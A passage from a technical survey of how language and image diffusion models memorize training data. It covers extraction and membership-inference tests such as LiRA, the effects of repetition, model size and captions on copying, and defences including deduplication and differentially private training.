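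The results depend heavily on the quality of the controls. The researchers found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. These often scored very high, which made the test too strict. Removing them raised the memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where a candidate had to beat every control. Controls that are harder to guess than the candidates make the test too lenient, because the threshold is then too low and the real false-positive rate exceeds the certified one.

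### Memorized but not extractable

A single book has no larger population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in each book and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. They first removed passages that the newer book quoted from older sources, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

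| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

These thresholds are so low because they apply to the probability of all 50 tokens together. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, and no 50-token passage of new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability.

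However, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing a passage with that probability. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and could almost certainly be generated within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim, or 18.7% allowing up to five edits.

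Using beam search instead of random sampling, the researchers recovered exact passages covering 10.4% of the book. Random sampling would probably have missed some of these passages, covering 1.8% of the book, in 100,000 attempts.

The 68.5% figure is less certain than the Wikipedia results. It has no certified false-positive rate, because its threshold is the highest score in one other book by the same author, and the two books may not be equally predictable. The exact threshold has a limited effect, though, since 55.6% of the book still passed when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher.

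They also use "memorized" more broadly than Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose definition requires that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy. A probability just above 10⁻²¹ suggests that training on the book left a trace in the model, but it doesn't mean anyone could recover the passage. The 12.3% figure is closer to what would count under the stricter definition.

### Completing text that was never in the training data

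Some researchers conclude that extraction is poor evidence of what a model trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model could still complete some passages word for word when they had been removed from its training data.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates this experiment with OLMo 2 1B. The researchers gave a partly trained model the first 25 tokens of training documents and looked for cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. They then picked 1,000 of these sequences and removed every exact occurrence from the data used to train a new model. Many of the sequences the first model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

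Cooper and colleagues reply that removing exact copies leaves near-duplicates behind. For instance, if a copyright notice dated 2013 is removed, versions with other years could remain in the training data. A model that completes the 2013 notice may have memorized one of those versions, so Cooper and colleagues would still count the notice as part of the training data. They also argue that if one extraction test fails, that can't discredit another test that compares its results with a proper baseline.

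Near-duplicates seem to be a convincing explanation for boilerplate, but they may not explain every case. When Liu and colleagues filtered the training data more aggressively, the remaining completions included days of the week with their dates, the letters of the alphabet, and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. A model can produce these from a pattern or general knowledge.

Such lists could pass the conformal test easily even if the model had not memorized those particular pages. The test's false-positive rate applies to Wikipedia passages as a whole, and few of the controls are likely to be as predictable as the alphabet. A fair test of a list would need other lists as controls.

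### Membership tests on small image models

The tests above compare different texts on the same model, whereas membership tests on images often take one picture and compare models that trained on it with models that didn't.

The simplest membership test, a threshold on the loss, needs no comparison. But it confuses memorized pictures with easy ones, since a plain blue sky has a low loss in any case. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this in four steps:

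1. Train a set of shadow models, each on a random half of the data.
2. Measure the loss of the picture under every shadow model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the picture, and another to the losses from models that didn't.
4. Measure the loss under the attacked model, and check which curve makes that value more likely.

For the blue sky, the two curves nearly coincide, so a low loss reveals almost nothing.

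"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023) also tested LiRA on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, using 16 shadow models. With the loss measured at timestep 100 of 1,000, LiRA identified 71% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified only 7%, but averaging the loss over 20 draws of noise and a mirrored version of each picture raised this to 44%. The easiest pictures to identify looked very different from the rest. The hardest all had duplicates, because a model that hadn't trained on one copy might have trained on another.

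The same team sampled about a million pictures from models of this kind and found copies of only 2.5% of the training pictures. Most training pictures therefore affected the loss without appearing in the output, much as most of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the matched comparison but could not be extracted.

### Why intermediate noise works best

LiRA worked best at intermediate noise levels, where the task is probably neither too easy nor too hard. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) explain this more mathematically for rectified flow, the form of flow matching used in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

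The network receives a mixture of picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, and has to predict the difference x − ε. Suppose the pixel values have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise. The covariance between each number in the input and the corresponding number in the target is then

(1 − t) × 1 − t × 1 = 1 − 2t

At t = 0.5 this is zero, so no linear rule can predict the target from the input. The network has to rely on more complicated patterns, which can include details of particular training pictures. Near t = 0 or t = 1, a simple rule predicts much of the target, so memorized details help less.

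Real pixels are correlated with their neighbours, so this is only an approximation. But Rao and Moyer's membership tests worked best near the midpoint on three datasets of small images. On larger photographs, their best test also peaked there, while a simpler one peaked at a slightly higher noise level.

Rao and Moyer also corrected for easy pictures by dividing the model's error by the size of the picture as a JPEG file, much as Carlini and colleagues used zlib to correct for repetitive text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of training pictures identified from 3.1% to 27.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.3% to 50.0% on TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger pictures. The correction takes little compute and needs no shadow models, but it doesn't apply directly to models that denoise a compressed version of the picture, as Stable Diffusion does. Rao and Moyer trained all the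 models themselves on at most 50,000 pictures, so the results may not hold for commercial models.

### Weak results on large pretrained models

LiRA is hard to apply to a model such as Stable Diffusion because it would require training dozens of similar models from scratch, as Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*. A fair evaluation also needs pictures that weren't in the training data but look just like those that were. Otherwise, a test may only detect differences between the two sets of pictures.

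Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, showed how much test results depend on which pictures from outside the training data are used. They ran three published loss-based tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 2,500 pictures from its training data and 2,500 from outside it. In one comparison, the outside pictures came from MS-COCO, a separate collection of photographs. In the other, they came from LAION, the web collection from which the training data was drawn. The table gives the share of training pictures identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

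| Test | Outside pictures from MS-COCO | Outside pictures from LAION |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| PIA | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 21.2% | 1.6% |

Random guessing would identify 1%, so the tests did little better than guessing once the training pictures and the other pictures were matched. The MS-COCO comparison was so easy that a classifier with no access to Stable Diffusion beat all three tests. On pictures not used to train it, the classifier correctly labelled 90% of Stable Diffusion's training pictures and wrongly labelled 12% of the others. The loss-based tests also did little better than chance on two other large models.

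Liang and You also tried tests that train a classifier on the diffusion model's internal features. One of these separated the matched LAION pictures perfectly when scored on the pictures used to train the classifier. On new pictures, it correctly labelled 70% of the diffusion model's training pictures but also labelled 27% of the outside pictures as training data. A false-positive rate measured on the data used to set the threshold can therefore be badly wrong.

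An earlier paper, *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (2023), reports identifying more than 24% of Stable Diffusion's training pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. How far this conflicts with Liang and You's result depends on how closely the pictures the 2023 paper used from outside the training set matched the training data.

The amount of training probably explains much of the difference between small and large models. According to Liang and You, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on each picture once, while the CIFAR-10 models in earlier studies were trained on each one hundreds of times. A single exposure lowers the loss only slightly, and random variation from the added noise can easily hide that change. Large text models seem to behave similarly. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports that Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models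 of up to a billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but it had limited effect on models trained for only one pass through their data.

These weak results are consistent with the successful extraction of pictures from Stable Diffusion. That attack found copies for only about one in 3,700 captions, even though it targeted the most duplicated pictures. A test on 2,500 ordinary training pictures could easily include no memorized ones.

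### Checking extracted text with membership tests

Membership tests could still help an attacker who has several possible continuations of a passage and doesn't know which is right. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, from December 2025, measured this with GPT-Neo 1.3B by generating 20 continuations for each of 1,000 prefixes from the model's training data and using different membership scores to pick the best continuation.

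More elaborate membership scores barely improved on ranking by plain likelihood. Plain likelihood ranked the exact continuation first for 50.8% of the prefixes, and the best membership score did so for 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 prefixes, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

Even the best method was wrong about half the time, so the researchers also tested whether membership scores could help an attacker reject the wrong answers. The most successful score, S-ReCaLL, compares how surprising the continuation is with and without the prefix:

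score = −log Pr(continuation) / −log Pr(continuation | prefix)

The score is high when the continuation is much more likely with the prefix than without it. Similar comparisons, with and without a class label, worked well on image models that predict tokens.

On the larger set, S-ReCaLL accepted 44.8% of the correct continuations while wrongly accepting 5% of the incorrect ones. Plain likelihood accepted 39.4% at the same error rate. A classifier that used only the words, without the model, accepted 16.3%. Combining all the scores helped a little more, but an attacker would need many examples with known answers to learn how to combine them.

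The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on the Enron emails and tried to confirm extracted phone numbers. Plain likelihood had an AUC of about 0.91 on both. S-ReCaLL did slightly better on one model and worse on the other, so it isn't a reliable improvement for this kind of private data.

These tests are also easier than ordinary membership inference, because the attacker already has a true prefix and only needs to tell the right continuation from wrong ones the model produced. Their accuracy therefore doesn't give the probability that an unknown document was in the training data.

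### What a calibrated test for pictures would need

The conformal test only ranks scores, so it doesn't require probabilities and could work with generated images. A researcher could generate 500 images from each training image's caption and use the highest SSCD similarity to the original as that training image's score. The researcher could then set the threshold by scoring captioned images from outside the training data in the same way, instead of using a fixed cut-off such as 0.7. This would detect copies of a training image only when its own caption produced them.

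The computation looks manageable. With 5,000 controls, the researcher would need 2.5 million extra pictures, far fewer than the 175 million in the 2023 attack.

Finding suitable controls would be harder. The 2023 attack targeted pictures with many near-duplicates in the training data, so the controls would need to be similarly widespread on the web but absent from that data. Photographs of products released after the training cutoff might work, but shops often reuse old backgrounds and templates. The researcher would have to search the training data for near-duplicates of each control, which outsiders cannot do if the company keeps that data private.

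Some image studies include parts of such a test, like the relative distance on CIFAR-10 and Kowalczuk and colleagues' check of their prefix lengths on pictures outside the training data. But none of the image extraction attacks described so far gives a certified false-positive rate for its copies.

Calibration would add little for a near-exact copy of a distinctive photograph, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. It would matter more for simple logos, plain backgrounds and partial copies, which a model could plausibly produce without having memorized a particular picture.

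## Which training examples are memorized, and why

Models memorize only a small part of their training data. The same four factors help determine which part for both text and images, though their effects differ somewhat.

| Factor | Language models | Image diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | More copies of a passage make it easier to extract | More copies of a picture matter most when they share a caption |
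| Model size | Larger models memorize more | Wider networks memorize more, but extra depth helps only up to a point |
| Length of training | A model can forget a passage that doesn't come back | Many passes over the same pictures eventually lead to copying |
| Context | A longer prefix recovers more text | A more distinctive caption leads to more copying |

### Repetition, size and context in text

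The standard measurements for text come from the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, who ran the greedy prefix test with 50-token suffixes on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They chose 1,000 sequences at each level of repetition, from 2 copies to about 900, because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text.

The share of sequences that a model completed rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, number of copies, and context length. Making the model ten times larger added 19 percentage points. Models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies in the training data, but often completed those with hundreds. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These percentages are high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. On randomly chosen sequences of 1,000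 tokens, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%.

Larger models are also better at guessing, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's correct completions came from memorization.

Later work on the Pythia models also found that larger models memorize more. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports that memorization roughly tripled from the smallest model (70 million parameters) to the largest (12 billion). *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that memorization rose with both model size and context length.

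The trends hold less well across model families, and size is a poor guide to memorization when the training data differ. Carlini and colleagues found that even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a modified and deduplicated version of GPT-Neo's training data, completed less of the original data than the smallest GPT-Neo.

Repetition was also a less reliable predictor for T5, a model that fills in missing words. T5 restored sequences with 138–158 copies more often than those with 159–196, because many sequences in the less repeated group were mostly blank space. T5 also memorized far less overall. Among sequences with 100 copies, a 3-billion-parameter T5 restored 3.5%, while a GPT-Neo of similar size completed 53.6%. The masked diffusion language models also leaked less than autoregressive ones, but they were tested with prefixes, whereas T5 had to restore a random 15% of the tokens.

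*Merlin* (2026) reports a finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Counting only exact copies can therefore greatly understate how often a model was trained on a passage.

### Inserting text at random

Text that occurs often on the web may also be simpler than other text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, each a randomly chosen number of times from 0 to 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

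The larger model memorized text after fewer copies, as expected. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the rest of the data.

Memorization also depended on when the repeated text appeared in training, a question that the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) had listed as underexplored. In the Hubble experiments, when all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them. Versions saved during training showed that it had learned the text and then forgotten it. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout. Forgetting may also explain why a larger training set reduces memorization, since the model is trained on more unrelated text between one copy and the next.

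The number of copies needed for memorization depends on the test. After the 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss, but verbatim reproduction showed a difference only from 16 copies. Memorization can also vary within a document. The models memorized a person's occupation, email address and identification number from the same biography to different degrees.

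Wei and colleagues also inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often. The smaller model memorized both about equally well, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. This suggests that Llama memorized *Harry Potter* mainly because its training data contained so many copies and quotations of the book, rather than because so many people write about it. However, the largest Hubble training set was only a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, which had 15 trillion tokens, so the result may not apply to Llama.

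### Why a diffusion model produces anything new

For diffusion models, it is possible to write down exactly what a perfect solution to the training task would do. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive it for a finite training set. Given a noisy picture xₜ, the best guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures:

best guess = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖xₜ − √aₜ · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − aₜ)) )

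The weights add up to 1, and the training pictures closest to the noisy picture get the most weight. If the squared distances to two training pictures are 10 and 12, their weights are about 73% and 27% when the noise variance, 1 − aₜ, is close to 1. If the variance falls to 0.1 and the distances stay the same, the nearer picture gets 99.995%. The guess therefore converges to a single training picture as the noise disappears, and that picture is the output.

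A denoiser that perfectly optimized its training objective would generate only copies of its training images. Real diffusion models generate new images because they fall short of this optimum, and researchers have to explain why falling short produces such useful results. Memorizing the training data is also the optimal solution to a language model's training task.

Gu and colleagues measured how close real networks come to the perfect solution on CIFAR-10. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A model trained on all 50,000 pictures produced no copies in 10,000 outputs. With only 1,000 training pictures and ten times the usual number of passes through them, over 90% of the outputs were copies.

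Finding no copies with the full dataset is consistent with the earlier extraction of a few hundred CIFAR-10 pictures from similar models. That experiment generated about a million outputs, and at its rate a sample of 10,000 would contain only two or three copies. The one-third rule also misses copies of pictures that have near-duplicates in the training set, because the output is then about equally close to its two nearest training pictures.

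Gu and colleagues compared networks by estimating the largest training set at which at least 90% of the outputs are copies. For the standard network, this was about 1,000 pictures. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised it to about 5,000. Adding layers also raised it at first, but beyond a certain depth it fell. Smaller pictures were much easier to memorize. Shrinking them from 32 to 8 pixels a side raised the standard network's figure to about 8,000.

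### When copying begins

A network may also fail to reach the perfect solution because training stops too early. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey pictures of faces and generated new ones at regular intervals. The pictures reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began much later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of training pictures, n:

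steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × n

Copying would begin after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures, and after about 3 million with 10,000. The model therefore produces good new pictures for longer when the training set is larger.

The perfect denoiser has a smooth part and a jagged part. The smooth part describes faces in general and would be nearly the same for another set of faces, while the jagged part depends on the particular training pictures. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so they tend to learn the smooth part before the jagged part, which takes longer to learn when there are more pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two stages of learning mathematically for a simplified network.

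A larger training set delays copying, and not only because the model sees each picture less often. In one experiment, every training step used the whole training set, so all the models had seen each picture equally often at any given step. The delay still grew in proportion to n, the number of pictures in the training set.

Doubling the network's width halved the training time it took to produce good pictures and to start copying training images. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent the jagged part, so it never starts copying. These experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, far smaller than Stable Diffusion.

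The theory describes when a model starts to copy its training set in general, not the copying seen in Stable Diffusion. In the experiments on faces, each step used up to 512 pictures, so a model had seen each training picture roughly 150,000 times before copying began. Stable Diffusion 1.5 saw each picture about once, according to Liang and You. Copying begins after fewer steps in wider networks and with Adam, the training method most developers use, but the gap is so large that Stable Diffusion's copies probably have other causes.

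The start of copying can be hard to notice during training. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 4,096 ImageNet pictures in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. The loss on pictures outside the training set kept falling even as the models began to copy heavily. This loss rose in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, but they measured it at a single low noise level. Averaging over all noise levels may hide such a rise. Rao and Moyer also found that the gap between training and validation loss was a poor guide to memorization in rectified flow.

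Sule and colleagues had more success with curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around a picture. On faces, the average curvature for training pictures diverged from the average for other pictures at about the point in training when copying accelerated. A developer can therefore use curvature to help decide when to stop training, but not to identify which pictures are most at risk, because the curvature at an individual picture did not predict how often the model copied it.

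### Captions as keys

Repetition alone is a poor predictor of which training images Stable Diffusion copies. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) searched 8 million of the model's training images for groups of at least 250 near-identical ones and found about 50 such groups. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied images from some of these groups, but only where the captions were also similar.

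Somepalli and colleagues then tested this directly by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets in which some pictures occurred several times. More repetition led to more copying when a picture's duplicates all had the same caption, but to slightly less when they had up to 20 different captions. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. When a picture has several captions, none of them is linked to it as strongly.

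Gu and colleagues found an even larger effect when they gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures its own label. Over 65% of the model's outputs were copies, compared with none for the same kind of model without labels. In a separate test with ten labels, random labels led to about as much copying as the true ones.

In Somepalli and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, captions of random words led to less copying than descriptive captions. This may be because they normally kept the text encoder fixed, so training could not change how it represented the random words. When they trained the encoder as well, copying with random captions rose considerably.

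Dataset size still matters when captions are distinctive. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's denoising network on 400 pictures from ten classes. They found that 22% of the outputs were copies when every picture had the caption "a picture", and 47% were when the caption named the class. With 2,000 pictures, both figures fell below 1%.

A distinctive caption is like a long text prefix in that both match few training examples. But lengthening the prefix when testing a language model only reveals more of what it has already memorized, while changing the captions used to train an image model changes how much it memorizes.

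Diffusion models sometimes copy a training picture even when the prompt doesn't match its caption. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 user-written prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 1.2% of the outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training picture. Some of these were false matches between simple textures, but others looked like real copies. In one of those, the prompt asked for a flower made of fire, while the matching training picture had a caption about orchids.

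### How guidance pulls the output towards one picture

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a caption that the model has memorized. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, follow this through the denoising steps. At the first step, the picture is pure noise. Without a caption, the best prediction is close to the average of all the training pictures, μ. With a memorized caption, the prediction is already close to the matching training picture, x*. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a factor of w, which gives

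guided prediction ≈ μ + w × (x* − μ)

Suppose one value in the average picture is 0.5 and the matching value in the training picture is 0.6. At w = 7.5, a common setting, the guided prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. This overshoots 0.6, but it pushes the noisy picture strongly toward the training picture.

The next step starts from this altered picture. The prediction without a caption now also moves towards the training picture, because traces of that picture are already in the input. If both predictions end up at the training picture, the difference between them disappears and guidance has nothing left to exaggerate:

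final picture − x* = (captioned prediction − x*) + (w − 1) × (captioned prediction − uncaptioned prediction)

The output is a copy when both terms on the right are close to zero. Text generation has a similar feedback effect without guidance, because each copied token makes the next one easier to predict.

Kim and colleagues tested this account on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 captions Webster had published, using 20 seeds for each. They counted a caption as memorized if any output had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to its training picture, and 135 captions qualified. For these captions, the captioned prediction tended to be closer to the training picture from the first step on. The uncaptioned prediction started near the average picture, as the theory predicts.

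This also explains why the tests by Webster and by Wen and colleagues can detect a memorized caption after one step. However, the theory assumes that the model already has a very low loss on the caption and its picture, so it explains how the model generates a memorized picture but not why the model memorized it.

### Padding in Stable Diffusion's text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be especially prone to copying because of how it processes short captions. Its text encoder, CLIP, always uses 77 positions and produces an embedding (a list of numbers) for each one. The program puts a marker after the caption's last word and repeats it to fill the remaining positions.

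CLIP's training only requires the end marker's embedding to match the picture, so this embedding becomes a summary of the whole caption. The repeated end markers produce near-copies of it. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that all previously known memorized captions had fewer than 40 tokens. Stable Diffusion therefore receives the summary of such a caption more than 30 times.

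One experiment tested which embeddings matter by blanking out different positions in 458 memorized prompts. Without the word embeddings, the new outputs still resembled the original ones, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.42. With only the embeddings of the start marker and the words, the similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures lost most of their quality.

Kim and No note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different text encoder, which doesn't pad captions with the end marker, and that it makes far fewer exact copies. This fits their explanation, but the developers also removed near-duplicates from its training data, so the drop could be due to either change or both. Many captions are short, yet the model doesn't copy pictures for most of them, so padding probably just makes the model more likely to reproduce pictures it has already memorized for other reasons.

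### Rare or typical examples

Researchers disagree about whether rare examples are more exposed than typical ones. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports that in membership tests on CIFAR-10, the images easiest to identify as training data looked very different from the rest. It also reports extracting three outliers from Imagen. A common explanation is that a model first learns what many examples have in common, after which unusual examples account for most of the remaining loss, so further training concentrates on them.

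Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the opposite order. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings. Each string starts as one symbol, and a set of rules splits every symbol into two, four times in a row, to give 16 symbols. Some rules are used more often than others, so some strings consist mostly of common parts.

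At intervals during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings made of common parts appeared earlier on average. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, so if all were equally likely, a model that followed the rules without copying would match a training string about 0.3 times in 100,000 attempts.

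The models also copied parts of strings before they copied whole ones. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared the share of generated parts found in the training data with the share expected from a model that only follows the rules:

partial memorization = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If the expected share is 30% and the observed share is 44%, the measure is (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 20%. It rose before whole copies became common. As copying began, the models also overused common parts and underused rare ones.

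A second experiment used 10,000 photographs of faces labelled for 40 features, such as baldness or lipstick. The model copied faces with common combinations of features earlier. The researchers counted copies using the one-third rule, which should miss more copies of typical faces because those faces have closer neighbours. The true difference may therefore be larger than they measured.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A membership test measures how much training on a picture changes the model's loss on it. The change is large for an unusual picture, because the model learns little about it from other pictures. The experiments on strings and faces record which examples a model outputs first when it has no prompt. A typical example can come out early and still be hard to identify with a membership test. In the attack on Imagen, the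 attacker also supplied each outlier's caption, which can help the model reproduce the picture. The three successes show that a model can memorize outliers, but they don't show that typical pictures are safer.

The order in which these small models copied examples still conflicts with the idea that training concentrates on unusual examples once a model has learned the common patterns. If it did, the unusual examples should have come out first, but they didn't. Nobody has run the same experiment on a large text-to-image model.

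The evidence for language models is mixed. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among memorized texts, and leave open whether their own result applies to models that predict the next token. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, at moderate levels of repetition, larger models memorized structurally complex sequences less than simple ones, while small models memorized them more. In the GPT-Neo study, the rarely repeated sequences that the largest model completed tended to be easy to continue. The model may have predicted some of these correctly without having memorized them, so a fair test of rare against typical text would need equally predictable passages from outside the training data for comparison.

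## Defences, and how well they hold for text and images

Repetition in the training data is the cause of memorization that developers can control most easily, so most defences start there. Others change the training procedure, intervene during generation, or modify the trained model.

### Removing duplicates before training

A suffix array makes exact repeats in text easy to find because its alphabetical list puts copies of a passage next to each other. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* scans this list once to find every repeated string of at least 50 tokens, then deletes the extra copies.

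This misses pages that a computer has filled in from a template. C4, a large collection of web text, contains airline pages that differ only in the country, the months and the number of flights a week. To catch these, the same paper treats each document as a set of five-term sequences and measures the overlap s between two documents, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. C4 has 360 million documents, too many to compare every pair, so a method called MinHash gives each document a short signature. Two documents become candidates for a closer check with probability

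1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that two documents become a candidate pair is about 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8 but only 1.6% for an overlap of 0.6, so the program spends little time on documents that are merely similar. It then checks each candidate pair by edit distance.

About 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in a collection of news articles were near-duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding ideas occurred 61,036 times in C4. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 outputs from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that were part of a copied passage of at least 50 tokens.

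| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Copying fell roughly tenfold, while perplexity on other text stayed the same or improved. Training also took less compute because the datasets shrank by up to 19%.

The models trained on deduplicated data still copied some of it, and did so more often when the prompt came from a document that originally had duplicates. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models on sequences that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, and found that removing exact duplicates cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. They suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined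 in several ways.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists well-known training sets, including RefinedWeb and Dolma, whose developers removed exact repeats. Near-duplicates contribute almost as much to memorization as exact copies, so such a dataset can still contain a lot of repetition that increases memorization. Deduplication also doesn't protect a password or medical record that occurs only once.

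For images, developers look for near-duplicates by comparing descriptors from networks such as CLIP. The researchers who extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures and retraining. The number of training pictures copied fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect on web-scale datasets, where extraction depends more on duplication.

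In Stable Diffusion 2, which also had a new text encoder, exact copies almost disappeared but template copies fell by only about half. Template copies are harder to prevent by cleaning the data. A program can delete a repeated paragraph from a web page and keep the rest, but when the same room appears in many photographs of carpets, the developer has to keep or discard each photograph whole.

### Differential privacy during training

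Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let M be the randomized training procedure. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the model would have turned out much the same without the example. The number δ allows for a tiny probability that this fails.

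Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training. In each update, the program:

1. picks a random batch of examples
2. computes each example's gradient separately, which is the change to the weights that would most reduce the loss on that example
3. shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C
4. averages the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights.

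*From Easy to Hard++* (2026), a paper on private image generation, gives the size of the update as

η × ( (1/B) × Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + (C/B) × noise )

where η is the learning rate, B is the expected batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides most of what remains.

Noise also causes the loss of quality. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its σ was 0.61, and noise was added to every parameter's gradient, so the total length of the noise before averaging was about 0.61 × C × √10⁹, or 19,000C. The gradients in a batch of 1,000 sequences can add up to at most 1,000C, so the noise would have been at least 19 times as long. Google instead used batches of about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens,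 and trained on 2,048 chips.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how quality depends on computation and the strength of the privacy guarantee. VaultGemma's developers extended these laws to choose their settings, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a secret when used on a model that never saw it, the chance with VaultGemma is at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4.

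This guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one work. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the standard rule for groups of examples, seven identical copies multiply ε by seven. The factor e^ε then rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which offers practically no protection. Differential privacy therefore complements deduplication but can't replace it.

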